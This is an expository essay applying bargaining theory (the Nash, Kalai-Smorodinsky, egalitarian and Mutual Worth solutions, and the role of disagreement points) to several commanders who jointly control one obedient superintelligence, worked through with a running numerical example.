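# Bargaining between rival commanders of one superintelligence: solutions, disagreement points and threats

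## What is being bargained over when several commanders share one superintelligence?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how people divide the gains from an agreement when they would all rather agree than not, but each prefers a different agreement. The mathematician John Nash gave the theory its modern form in 1950. Economists apply it to a buyer and a seller haggling over a price, or a worker and an employer negotiating a wage.

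It also applies when two people, companies or states jointly command a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human organisation. Suppose the system obeys them and could overpower every other force in the world combined. One commander wants it to spend its time, energy and materials on one thing, and the other wants something else. They are bargaining over the system's effort and, through that, most of what the future could contain.

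The shared superintelligence is the *servant*. A *commander* is anyone whose orders the servant's makers built it to follow (economists and computer scientists usually say "principal").

Critch and Russell (2017) posed roughly this question for AI in *Servant of Many Masters*. They imagined principals (individuals, companies or states) that jointly obtain an agent to act for them, and asked how much the agent should prioritise each one's interests. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has since proposed a formal bargaining procedure for an AI system with many users. Critch and Russell have the principals choose the agent's *policy*, a rule for what it does in every situation it might meet, before the agent exists. They left to future work the case where the principals keep some control afterwards, as a commander who can still give orders does.

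### Why there might be only one system to share

Two rival developers could each build their own system instead of sharing one. Critch and Russell worried that if two nations could not agree on a policy for a joint system, both would start to prefer separate systems, which could lead to an arms race that left each with less time to make its own system safe. Critch's main motive for the work was to make joint ownership attractive enough to avoid such a race.

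A second reason to share one superintelligence is that two separate ones might end up at war. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, by Torges, argues that separately developed superintelligences might fail to reach a bargain even if each is a skilled negotiator that serves its developer faithfully, because their training may have left them with different standards for an acceptable offer. For example, one might propose a division of territory that the other is committed to rejecting as unfair, leading to war. A joint system avoids this because there is no second system to fight. Torges also expects an agreement to build one system to be much harder to back out of.

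Two teams that merge, however, need a new administrative structure, whereas an agreement to give separate systems compatible features mostly enforces itself, because both sides lose by deviating. Torges knew of no case of rivals merging their projects to solve this kind of coordination problem. CERN and the International Space Station came about because the partners needed each other's money or expertise. Torges thinks a joint system is most likely among a few private developers who take the stakes seriously. Competing national projects may be far more reluctant to merge.

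So a superintelligence shared by several commanders is possible but probably not the default outcome. Even if developers build one together, they still have to settle how it trades off their conflicting goals. Before the system exists, a developer who dislikes the terms can leave and build another, so a failure to agree means a race. If they put off the question until the joint system exists and outmatches everything else, leaving to build a rival is no longer an option.

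### What the case assumes

The assumptions are strong, and they do different jobs.

The analysis depends most on the assumption of obedience. The servant carries out whatever policy the commanders agree on and has no competing aims of its own. This makes agreements binding in a way that treaties between states are not, because the servant itself executes the deal and neither commander can stop it. Obedience also means that when the commanders fail to agree, the servant follows some instruction for that case, called the *default rule*. Neither commander can direct the servant alone unless the default rule allows it. If the servant were not obedient, it would be a third party to the bargain, stronger than the other two, and almost none of the analysis would hold.

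The case also assumes that no other AI system can resist the servant and that no outside army or economy matters. A state among the commanders may still have soldiers and factories, but they are useless against the servant or anyone it protects. The answers to two later questions, what happens if the talks fail and whether threats work, depend on this assumption. A commander with a second-best AI, or with missiles the servant could not intercept, would get something by walking away and could hurt the other commander unaided. The more this outside force was worth, the closer the answers would be to those of ordinary bargaining. The formulas for dividing the gains do not need the assumption and work just as well for bargaining over wages.

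We also assume, only for convenience, that the commanders know each other's wishes and agree about the facts. Critch and Russell's main theorem concerns principals who disagree about the facts, and it changes the analysis considerably.

### Utilities, lotteries and the feasible set

The theory requires a number, called a *utility*, for how much each commander wants each outcome. The standard way to set utilities uses lotteries. A commander's worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. For any outcome in between, the commander chooses between getting it for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the value of p at which the commander is indifferent between the two. If a compromise is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of total victory, the compromise has a utility of 0.7. The utility of a lottery is then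 the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

Each policy for the servant then produces one number per commander. The *feasible set* is the set of all combinations of these numbers that some policy can produce.

In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot must give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or cut it in half for them to share. Each of them gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none (only the ends of the scale, 0 and 30, are arbitrary). The three policies yield the points (30, 0), (0, 30) and (20, 20). The robot can also randomise. If it tosses a fair coin between giving Alice the whole cake and cutting it in half, the expected utilities are (25, 10), halfway between the points for those two policies. By varying the odds it can reach any point on the line between them, and by mixing all three policies it can reach any point in the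 triangle they form.

A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Every feasible set is convex once lotteries count as policies, and *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (2018) adds lotteries to its model for that reason. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that both of the prominent bargaining solutions, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, require convexity. For a servant, convexity matters most when the dispute is over something that nobody can split, such as whether to dismantle the Moon for materials, because a lottery may then be the only compromise.

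Some feasible points are wasteful. A coin toss for the whole cake gives Alice and Bob 15 each, while cutting it would give them 20 each. A point is *Pareto-optimal* if no policy gives one commander more without giving another less, and the *Pareto frontier* consists of all such points. For the cake, it is the bent line from (30, 0) through (20, 20) to (0, 30). Commanders with a very capable servant should find it fairly easy to agree that they want a point on the frontier, but they disagree about which one.

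### The running example

Let the servant's effort be one unit. Commander A receives a share x of it and commander B the rest, 1 − x. A's utility is x, and B's is the square root of 1 − x. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the same two utilities for dividing a pie.

| Share of effort to A | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
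| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

With A's utility on the horizontal axis, the frontier bows outward, shallow at the left and very steep at the right. Giving A the first quarter of the effort lowers B's utility by only 0.13, while giving A the last quarter lowers it by 0.5. B cares much more about getting some of the effort than about getting all of it. B might be a government that mainly wants its own territory safe and prosperous, and A a movement that wants to settle as many galaxies as it can and values each one equally.

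Under the lottery definition, these numbers mean that B, who is risk averse, would accept a guaranteed quarter of the servant in place of a fair coin toss for all of it. A, who is risk neutral, would accept no less than a guaranteed half. Lotteries do not improve on the curve because of B's risk aversion. For example, a coin toss for the whole servant gives (0.5, 0.5), but both prefer a 60–40 split in A's favour, which gives about (0.6, 0.63).

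Adding up the numbers in a row of the table has no meaning so far, so we can't conclude that the fourth row, which sums to 1.25, is better than the last one, which sums to 1. Each commander's scale has its own zero and unit, and doubling all of B's numbers would describe the same preferences. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, compares such a rescaling to changing the currency for one of the players.

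Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by “multimatum”*, show the difficulty with a mirror image of this example. Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus, co-consuls of Rome in 59 BC, must settle on a single policy. Raising Caesar's utility from 0.8 to 1 lowers Bibulus's from about 0.4 to 0. The two men's preferences don't determine whether that is a good trade. Echenique and Núñez therefore propose a common scale, on which a policy's worth to a consul is the fraction of all possible policies that he likes no better. For A and B, this scale would give B the value 1 − x instead of its square root, and the frontier would become a straight line on which one commander's gain always equals the other's loss.

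The phrase "all possible policies" is the weak spot, because someone has to decide how to count them, for instance whether fifty slightly different plans for Mars are one policy or fifty. Echenique and Núñez say that the measure should be one that people accept, and they leave deriving it from first principles to future work. Commanders who already distrust each other would have good reason to fight over the measure. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule instead pick the same outcome however anyone rescales their own utility, so nobody has to compare A's gain with B's.

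### What each side has if the talks fail

The frontier shows which outcomes the commanders could reach, but not which one to choose. To choose among them, bargaining theory uses the *disagreement point*, the utilities that the commanders receive if they reach no agreement. The commanders measure their gains from this point, so moving it usually changes the division.

In ordinary bargaining, existing circumstances determine the baseline. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) defines the baseline as what the players get if they decide not to participate. This is easy to identify in a market, where the seller keeps the house, the buyer keeps the money, and each can use what they kept.

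A commander who gives up using the superintelligence has no other way to act, because soldiers and factories are assumed to be useless and no other system is available. The commander's outcome then depends on what the superintelligence does while the commanders haven't agreed on its orders.

Garrido-Merchán describes a market in which two traders each hold a left glove and a third holds a right glove. Like a commander, a trader alone has no use for what they own, because an unmatched glove is worth nothing. For the commanders, though, the result of failing to agree depends on what the superintelligence does without agreed orders. It might shut down, go on carrying out last week's orders, or protect everyone on Earth and do nothing else, and the commanders would value these outcomes very differently.

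Formal work mostly takes the disagreement point as given. In *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, it is a lottery set outside the model. Echenique and Núñez's compromise rule has no disagreement point, though they suggest a version with a status quo as a next step. Garrido-Merchán, writing for people who train AI systems, describes the disagreement point as something "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit".

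The disagreement point also determines the *ideal point*, which lists the most each commander could get if every other commander received only their disagreement utility. Suppose failure to agree leaves A and B with nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). Each could then get at most the whole servant, so the ideal point is (1, 1), which no policy can achieve because A and B cannot both have the whole servant.

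Suppose instead that if bargaining fails, the servant spends half its effort on A's projects and leaves the other half idle. The disagreement point is then (0.5, 0). A can still get as much as 1, but B can get at most 0.71, since A would reject anything below 0.5. The most B can get has fallen, although neither commander has made an offer or changed what they want.

In Garrido-Merchán's pie example, the disagreement point is (0, 0), which makes sense because neither side gets any pie without a deal. For the servant, (0, 0) amounts to a default rule that it does nothing either commander values until they agree. This simplifies the calculations, but nothing in the set-up so far justifies it.

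## How do the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions divide the servant's effort?

A *bargaining solution* is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and picks one outcome. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes such a rule as either a prediction of what rational bargainers will agree to or advice of the kind an arbitrator gives. Nash meant his rule as a prediction. Commanders of an obedient servant could also use such a rule as an order, by telling the servant to work out the solution and carry it out.

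In this section, A and B both get nothing if they fail to agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The next section covers other disagreement points.

### Nash's four axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, listed conditions, or axioms, that an agreement between two rational people should meet, rather than modeling their offers and counteroffers. He proved that only one rule meets all the axioms.

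The first axiom, *Pareto efficiency*, requires the outcome to lie on the Pareto frontier. Two rational commanders would not settle for one policy if another gave both of them more.

*Symmetry* requires that the commanders get equal utility when their positions are identical, meaning that swapping their utilities changes neither the feasible set nor the disagreement point. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.

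*Scale invariance* means that doubling all of B's utilities, or adding 5 to each, does not change the chosen policy.

The fourth axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is the most disputed. It requires the commanders to choose the same outcome even if some of the options they would have rejected disappear. Nash argued that if A and B would agree to give A two-thirds of the effort when every split is available, they should also be willing to promise each other not to seek any split that gives A more than 90%. The promise leaves them with a smaller set of splits, but that set still includes the one they would have chosen, so they should make the same choice.

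The first three axioms can settle some disputes without the fourth. Suppose A and B disagree only about whether to turn the Moon into telescopes or computers, and no mixture is possible. The frontier is then a straight line from A's total victory to B's, and rescaling makes it symmetric. The three axioms therefore give each commander a utility of one half, which means a fair coin toss. Nash remarked that a fair bargain may consist of leaving the matter to chance. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* calls such problems triangular and notes that every standard solution gives each side at least the value of the coin toss.

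### The product formula

The one rule that meets all four axioms picks the outcome that maximises the product of the commanders' gains over the disagreement point:

(A's utility − A's disagreement utility) × (B's utility − B's disagreement utility)

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two commanders' gains, which amounts to comparing percentages. A small change in policy raises the product if it increases one commander's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces the other's. Rescaling a commander's utility leaves these percentages unchanged, so applying the rule doesn't require comparing A's units with B's.

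In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter small belongings. At the solution, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill instead kept his ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, his gain would rise by a sixth to 14 and Jack's would fall by a fifth to 4, reducing the product to 56.

For the servant, the disagreement utilities are zero, so the product is x × √(1 − x), where x is A's share of the effort. The same x maximises the square of the product, x²(1 − x), which is easier to work with. Its derivative, 2x − 3x², is zero at x = 2/3. A therefore gets two-thirds of the effort and a utility of 0.667, while B gets one-third and a utility of √(1/3), or 0.577.

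### Why the axioms lead to the product

The proof is short, and the running example is enough to follow it.

Scale invariance means we can rescale both utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). For the servant, this means dividing A's utilities by 0.667 and B's by 0.577. The largest possible product is now 1.

No feasible point can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose (1.8, 0.3), whose utilities add up to 2.1, were feasible. The commanders could then hold a lottery with a 10% chance of that point and a 90% chance of (1, 1), which would give them expected utilities of (1.08, 0.93). The product would be about 1.004, but the maximum is 1. The same argument rules out every other point whose utilities add up to more than 2, though the lottery may need to give that point less than a 10% chance.

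So the whole feasible set fits inside the triangle of points where neither utility is negative and the two add up to at most 2. The triangle is symmetric, so if A and B were bargaining over all of it, efficiency and symmetry would give them (1, 1). The feasible set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence the answer there is (1, 1) too. Undoing the rescaling gives the Nash solution.

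The triangle includes outcomes the commanders can't reach. In the original units, one corner gives A a utility of 1.33, a third more than A would get from the servant's entire effort. The proof finds what the commanders would choose if the whole triangle were available, then uses independence to conclude that they would choose the same outcome from their actual options. The result depends on that step, so independence is the first assumption to question if one dislikes the Nash solution.

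### Why B's modest wants cost B

Under the Nash solution, B gets only a third of the effort, although the two commanders have equal standing and equal skill. At an equal split, moving 1% of the servant's effort from B to A raises A's utility from 0.5 to 0.51, a gain of 2%, and lowers B's from 0.707 to 0.7, a loss of only 1%. The product of their utilities rises, so the equal split is not the Nash solution. The product keeps rising as more effort goes to A, until A has two-thirds. At that point, moving a further 1% would raise A's utility and lower B's by the same percentage, about 1.5%.

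B is easy to satisfy, so B loses little by conceding some of the servant's effort. B would also give up a lot to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing, and a bargainer who fears a breakdown gets worse terms. Kıbrıs uses the same pair of utilities in an example where the European Union negotiates a tariff with a country that wants to join. The Nash tariff is half the maximum when both sides are risk neutral, and it falls to a third, in the Union's favour, when the candidate country becomes risk averse.

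The government that wants a safe and prosperous territory therefore gets less of the servant's effort than the movement that wants every galaxy. Whether this is unfair depends on what the commanders think they are dividing. B values its third of the effort as much as a 58% chance of commanding the servant alone, so it hasn't done badly by its own standards. But someone who thinks they are dividing the effort itself will see the movement getting twice as much as the government because it wants more.

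### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's first three axioms and rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives. They thought the outcomes a bargainer could have had should affect what the bargainer gets, even if nobody was going to choose those outcomes.

To see the problem, suppose we change the running example so that A runs out of reachable galaxies once the servant spends two-thirds of its effort on them, and any further effort is worth nothing to A. By independence, the Nash solution doesn't change, and A still gets two-thirds of the effort. But this is now everything A could want, so only B sacrifices anything.

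Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with *individual monotonicity*. This axiom requires that a commander get no less than before if the feasible set grows while the other commander's best possible outcome stays the same.

The Nash solution breaks this axiom, as the running example shows. Suppose the servant invents a method for meeting all of A's wishes while still leaving B with a utility of 0.5. With lotteries, the new frontier is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5). At every level of utility for A, B can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. If a is A's utility, the product along this line is a × (1 − a/2), which is largest at a = 1. The Nash solution therefore moves from (0.667, 0.577) to (1, 0.5). A gets all its wishes, and the invention leaves B worse off even though it improved B's options.

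A defender of Nash could answer that the invention lets B satisfy A while giving up much less, and that a sensible bargain takes advantage of such opportunities. This is a fair reply if the aim is to get a lot of value out of the servant, but it would be hard to persuade B to accept it.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky formula

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives every commander the same fraction of their largest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as it can be. On a graph, the solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. Howard Raiffa had described the rule in 1953, but Kalai and Smorodinsky supplied the axioms.

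In the running example the ideal point is (1, 1), so the line consists of the points where A and B have equal utility. The solution is where x = √(1 − x). Squaring both sides gives x² + x − 1 = 0, and the positive root is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Both commanders get a utility of about 0.618, and A gets 62% of the effort while B gets 38%.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution handles the two altered cases very differently from the Nash solution. When A can use only two-thirds of the effort, the ideal point is (0.667, 1), and the solution gives A 0.48 and B 0.72, which is 72% of each commander's best possible gain. With the invention, each commander gets 0.667, up from 0.618.

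Kıbrıs gives a proof that uses a smaller set inside the feasible set, whereas Nash's proof uses a larger set that contains it. Kıbrıs first rescales the problem so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), as they already are in the example. The feasible set then contains a kite with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 1), which has the same ideal point. The kite is symmetric, so if it were the whole feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would give both commanders 0.618. By monotonicity, neither commander can get less than that in the real feasible set. Since (0.618, 0.618) is on the real frontier, neither can get more unless the other gets less, so each must get exactly 0.618.

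B gets a larger share of the effort under Kalai-Smorodinsky than under Nash, but its modest wants still reduce its share. Two risk-neutral commanders would split the effort equally under either rule. When the division involves no chance, as here, one commander's risk aversion helps the other under both rules.

Kalai-Smorodinsky has its own version of the invention problem. Suppose A begins with a use for only two-thirds of the effort, and then the servant finds more galaxies. The discovery takes nothing away from B, but it raises A's ideal point from 0.667 to 1 and moves the solution from (0.48, 0.72) to (0.618, 0.618), so B loses. The Nash solution doesn't change. Under each rule, then, B would prefer the servant not to make certain discoveries. This is a practical problem if the commanders bargain again whenever the servant learns something. It mostly goes away if they bargain once, over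 a policy in Critch and Russell's sense, which already covers what the servant will do after each discovery.

### The egalitarian solution

The *egalitarian solution*, which Kalai proposed in 1977, picks the highest outcome at which all commanders gain the same number of units over the disagreement point. If the feasible set grows in any way, no commander gets less.

In the running example it coincides with Kalai-Smorodinsky and gives both commanders a utility of 0.618, but only because both utility scales run from 0 to 1. If we rescale A's utilities to run from 0 to 2, the equation becomes 2x = √(1 − x), and A's share of the effort falls from 62% to 39% even though A's wishes haven't changed.

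The egalitarian solution therefore needs a common scale on which one unit for A equals one unit for B. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a basic split in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers with no meaning outside one person's preferences. The egalitarian solution treats them as something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Two companies sharing a servant for profit could measure everything in money. A government and a movement that wants galaxies have no such measure, and they could easily fight over one, as the previous section described.

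### Unequal weights

Nash's symmetry axiom is also open to question. Dropping it while keeping the other three gives the *weighted Nash solution*, which raises each commander's gain to a power before multiplying. The powers are the commanders' weights, and they add up to 1. If A's weight is p, A's share of the effort in the running example is 2p/(1 + p). Equal weights give A two-thirds again. To get as much effort as A, B needs twice A's weight, which means two-thirds for B and one-third for A.

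Economists usually call the weights "bargaining power", which names the thing that needs explaining. What could make one commander's weight larger than another's?

One possible reason for unequal weights is that one side has more commanders. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) connects unequal weights to bargaining among several copies of the same player. If A is really two commanders with identical wishes, A's gain appears twice in the Nash product. This is the same as giving A a weight of two-thirds, and A's side gets 80% of the effort.

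*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) is about compromise between distant civilisations that cannot communicate, but one of its examples would also fit three commanders. Two players want the same thing, a third wants something else, and they have one unit of extra utility to divide. The Nash solution gives the like-minded pair two-thirds of it, and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives them half. Treutlein approves of the Nash division and thinks half is wrong, because the pair makes up two of the three players.

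That is persuasive if the two are separate people whose claims existed before the bargain, but much less so if a movement can raise its share of the effort from 67% to 80% by getting a second member appointed as a commander. Headcount can justify weights only if the bargainers can't change it, for example because it is the number of citizens each state had at some past date.

A commander might also claim a larger weight for having paid for most of the servant. The bargaining solutions don't account for this, since they use only the feasible set and the disagreement point. The payment also gives no leverage once the servant exists, because the commander can't take the money or the chips back. Before then, an investor can refuse to join without a promise of a larger weight. So paying more can justify a larger weight as a term of the original deal, which the servant can then enforce, but it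 is a poor argument to raise for the first time afterwards.

Strength is a worse reason for a larger weight, because the disagreement point already reflects how well a commander would do without an agreement, and the weight would count that advantage twice. Skill and patience depend on how the commanders negotiate, which a later section covers. If none of these reasons applies, equal weights seem the natural choice, though mostly because there is no argument for anything else.

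### Armstrong's Mutual Worth solution

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a rule that takes power into account. In *Gains from trade* (2013), he imagines a galactic republic meeting a slug that owns, at most, one leaf. A rule that puts their utilities on the same abstract scale and adds them up gives the slug a good part of the galaxy's production, which the republic would never accept.

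Armstrong's *Mutual Worth* solution sets each party's utility to 0 at the default and 1 at the outcome where that party controls all of the other's decisions, then maximises the sum of the two utilities. The republic can gain only a leaf, so the rule scales that tiny gain up to 1 and scales up the republic's other preferences by the same factor. The slug can gain a galaxy, so the rule scales its preferences down to almost nothing. Maximising the sum therefore mostly satisfies the republic's preferences.

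When both commanders get nothing by default, there is no such imbalance to correct. A commander who controls the other's decisions has the servant to itself, which is worth 1 to either of them. The rule maximises x + √(1 − x), where x is A's share of the effort. The derivative is 1 − 1/(2√(1 − x)), which is zero when √(1 − x) = 0.5, so x = 0.75. A's payoff is 0.75 and B's is 0.5.

Economists have a close counterpart called the Relative Utilitarian solution. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) groups it with the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Each rule in this family scales both sides' utilities from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at the maximum, then maximises some function of the scaled utilities.

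| Solution | What it maximises after scaling | A's share of effort | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller utility | 62% | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Nash | the product | 67% | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Mutual Worth | the sum | 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 |

B does worst under the rule that maximizes the sum of utilities. That rule shifts effort from B to A as long as A gains more than B loses, which leaves B with a quarter of the effort. B's utility is then 0.5, the same as its expected utility from a fair coin toss for the whole servant.

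Armstrong argues for the sum rule by comparing expected utilities. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives both parties the same scaled utility h. The sum rule gives them x and y, and x + y is at least 2h because the rule picks the largest sum available. Someone who is equally likely to be on either side therefore expects at least as much from the sum rule. In the running example, they expect 0.625 from the sum rule and 0.618 from Kalai-Smorodinsky. This tiny improvement is available only to someone who doesn't yet know which side they will be on. That might describe an agent that expects to meet many unknown partners, but A and B bargain once, and each knows which side they are on.

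### Wei Dai's objections and Armstrong's reply

In the comments on *Gains from trade*, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave two examples in which the rule behaves badly.

In the first, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every unit equally. Bob gets a utility of 1 from his first unit, only 0.1 from the next 0.9 units, and nothing from any more. Since Bob can gain at most 0.1, the rule multiplies his utility by 10. Those 0.9 units then count for more if they go to Bob than if Alice keeps them, so Bob ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units and Alice with 0.1.

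In the second example, Alice and Carol both value every unit equally, but Alice owns very slightly more. She therefore has slightly less to gain from Carol than Carol has from her, so the rule scales her utility up more and gives her everything. If Carol had owned slightly more, Carol would have got everything. Another commenter pointed out that Alice would therefore refuse a gift that enriched both of them but left Carol ahead.

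Armstrong agreed with the calculations but replied that any rule that maximises a sum will pick one end of a straight frontier, and that this is not a flaw if the utilities are right. The utilities already include each person's attitude to risk, so a middle outcome is no better than an even chance of either end. Armstrong also expected straight stretches of frontier to be short in practice, because most people value extra resources less the more they have.

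Wei Dai answered that the sum can leave someone worse off than having no deal, and that a rule must explicitly exclude such outcomes to avoid them. Armstrong had already accepted in the post that one party might gain 1/2 while the other loses 1/4, arguing that such losses even out over many encounters. When Wei Dai described an Alice who knows roughly whom she will meet, Armstrong conceded that she would prefer Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky.

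This concession is close to decisive for commanders. Two movements that each want as many galaxies as possible are in the same position as Alice and Carol, and no later encounters will make up for losing everything. Treutlein rejects the rule because a rational party would refuse a compromise that leaves it worse off than no compromise. A commander can refuse by withholding agreement.

Treutlein adds that every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so maximising a sum does not set any one point apart. In the running example, the Nash solution maximises 0.87 times A's utility plus B's. Whichever rule the commanders use to agree on a point, they can then usually give the servant a single goal, a weighted sum of their utilities, and it no longer has to treat its work as a negotiation.

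### Three or more commanders

The Nash solution extends easily to more than two commanders. It maximises the product of all their gains, and the same four axioms single it out. It also ensures that nobody gains by reopening part of an agreement, a property that Treutlein finds especially appealing and that the economist Terje Lensberg used in 1988 to characterise the solution. If commanders A, B and C have agreed, and A and B then reopen their part of the deal while C's utility stays fixed, C's factor in the product is constant, so the same division between A and B still maximises the product.

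The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is more troublesome because it can withhold something from one commander without benefiting the others. Suppose A and B each want the servant's whole effort and value every part of it equally, while C only wants the servant to protect a small island from storms, which takes almost no effort. Each could get 1 if the others didn't matter, so the ideal point is (1, 1, 1). A's and B's utilities can't add up to more than 1, so the largest fraction of the ideal that all three can have is one half, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The servant would have to give C only a 50% chance of protection, although it could protect the island fully without leaving A and B any worse off. The Nash solution gives (0.5, 0.5, 1).

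This can't happen with two commanders. If B could gain without A losing anything, mixing that better outcome with A's favourite would leave both better off, unless A already had the maximum. In that case, equal fractions would give B the maximum too, so B could not gain.

The usual repair is to apply the rule in steps. The first step raises everyone's fraction together as far as possible. Later steps keep raising the fractions of those who can still gain without anyone else losing, which brings C up to 1. *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2015) gives axioms for a family of such rules with unequal weights, including a weaker version of Lensberg's property that takes account of how the ideal values change when some of the parties bargain again. Treutlein finds the axioms for Kalai-Smorodinsky with many parties contrived compared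 with Nash's, but a servant could easily carry out the repair.

With very many commanders, the more serious difference between the two rules is how they respond to the number of people who share a preference. Kosoy considers a bargain among all the users of an AI system, possibly everyone on Earth, in which the disagreement point is that everyone dies. Millions of people wish ill on certain famous or infamous individuals. Kosoy worries that the Nash solution would give such a person something better than death, but perhaps not much better.

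If harming one person would raise the gains of a thousand others by 1% each, the product of those others' gains would grow by a factor of about 21,000. The Nash solution would then favour the harm even if it cut the victim's gain to a twenty-thousandth of what it was. Kosoy therefore prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which in effect maximises the smallest fraction anyone gets of their best possible gain. Under that solution, nobody else's fraction can be high while the victim's is close to zero. Kosoy allows that this protection might fail if users' best possible gains differ enormously.

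Because Kalai-Smorodinsky ignores how many users share a wish, it also protects users whom almost nobody would want protected. Suppose a million users have wishes that the servant could fulfil all at once, and one fanatic wants a world in which none of the others gets anything. The only compromise is a lottery between the two worlds. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives the fanatic's world a 50% chance, while Nash gives it a chance of about one in a million. Kosoy suggests that either rule might need to exclude users with extreme wishes, but someone would then have to decide which wishes are too extreme.

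## What can the disagreement point be if nobody can act without the servant?

Every division worked out so far for A and B started from a disagreement point of (0, 0), on the assumption that the servant does nothing of value to either of them until they agree. Other assumptions about the servant give other divisions.

For rival commanders, the choice of disagreement point matters more than the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares the Nash product with the sum of utilities, does not count the choice of disagreement point as a significant assumption. It notes that the point is often zero, an extreme value or the result of some default strategy.

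### Why the default rule fixes the disagreement point

If the talks between A and B collapse for good, each commander's disagreement utility is whatever the resulting world is worth to them. Either commander can try to change that world by sending an army, building a factory or training another AI, but the servant could stop any of these, so they succeed only if it stands aside. The outcome therefore depends on what the servant chooses to do, including whether it stands aside.

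An obedient servant acts on its instructions. A and B have failed to agree on any, and neither can give orders alone, so the servant follows the default rule, which is the instruction already in place for this case. The default rule therefore determines the disagreement point.

Even if a servant's makers never thought about deadlock, the servant will still do something when one occurs, such as carry on with its current tasks, and that behaviour serves as the rule.

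Negotiation teachers call a party's fallback its BATNA, short for "best alternative to negotiated agreement". Sebenius, in *BATNAs in negotiation*, traces the idea to the disagreement points of game theory. He also criticises the common description of a BATNA as independent of the other side, because in many relationships each side's fallback depends on the other's. Rival commanders are an extreme case, since both fallbacks come from the same instruction to the servant.

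Bargainers in some other models have a fallback of their own. The two nations in Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) have not built their shared system yet, so they can still build separate machines. The distant civilisations in Treutlein's model can each pursue their own goals in their own part of the universe. Once the servant exists and outmatches everything, its commanders have no separate machine or region to fall back on unless the default rule gives them one.

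Critch (2022) points out in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both need a fixed disagreement point, and that people have one only if they have a protected place to walk away to, which for many is home. Even then, the talks can affect what happens afterwards, as when someone makes a threat during a business negotiation and the other party calls the police. For commanders, the servant provides the protection that people get from their homes and the police. If the default rule ignores what anyone said in the talks, it can keep the disagreement point more stable than a home could.

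The argument also applies to arbitration. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that work for different people, lists the ways to resolve a dispute when nobody has authority over everyone. The parties can agree, follow an arbitration policy they settled in advance, or go to an arbiter they both accept. An arbiter's ruling on the servant has no effect unless the servant carries it out, so "do what the arbiter decides" is another default rule.

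Changing a sentence in the servant's instructions is enough to improve a commander's disagreement point, whereas someone in ordinary bargaining has to change their circumstances, perhaps by finding another job offer or saving money. Who gets to write the servant's instructions is a separate dispute, covered in a later section.

### What the commanders still hold

The argument assumes that nothing outside the servant matters. Commanders do keep a few things of their own, though.

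A commander's citizens could refuse to work, but this would not harm the other commander if the servant does every job better. The exception is an early period in which the servant still needs people to run its power stations and chip factories. During that period, a commander whose citizens run them could bring the servant to a halt, so their refusal to work would harm the other commander.

Commanders may also know things that the servant can't find out. Critch suggests that one player might give up some control over a shared machine in exchange for what the other knows. Suppose A has a secret that would make the servant's work for B 10% more valuable to B. If A and B bargain over everything at once from (0, 0), A gets nothing for sharing the secret. Sharing it multiplies B's utilities by 1.1, but such rescaling doesn't change how the Nash solution divides the servant's effort. A still gets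 two-thirds of the effort, while B's utility rises from 0.577 to 0.635.

A does better by holding the secret back until A and B have a deal. That deal becomes the disagreement point for a second bargain, over the secret alone. In the second bargain, A's share of the effort rises from 66.7% to 69.6%, and B's utility ends up at 0.607. A gains from the secret only because the servant is already carrying out a deal that A can fall back on.

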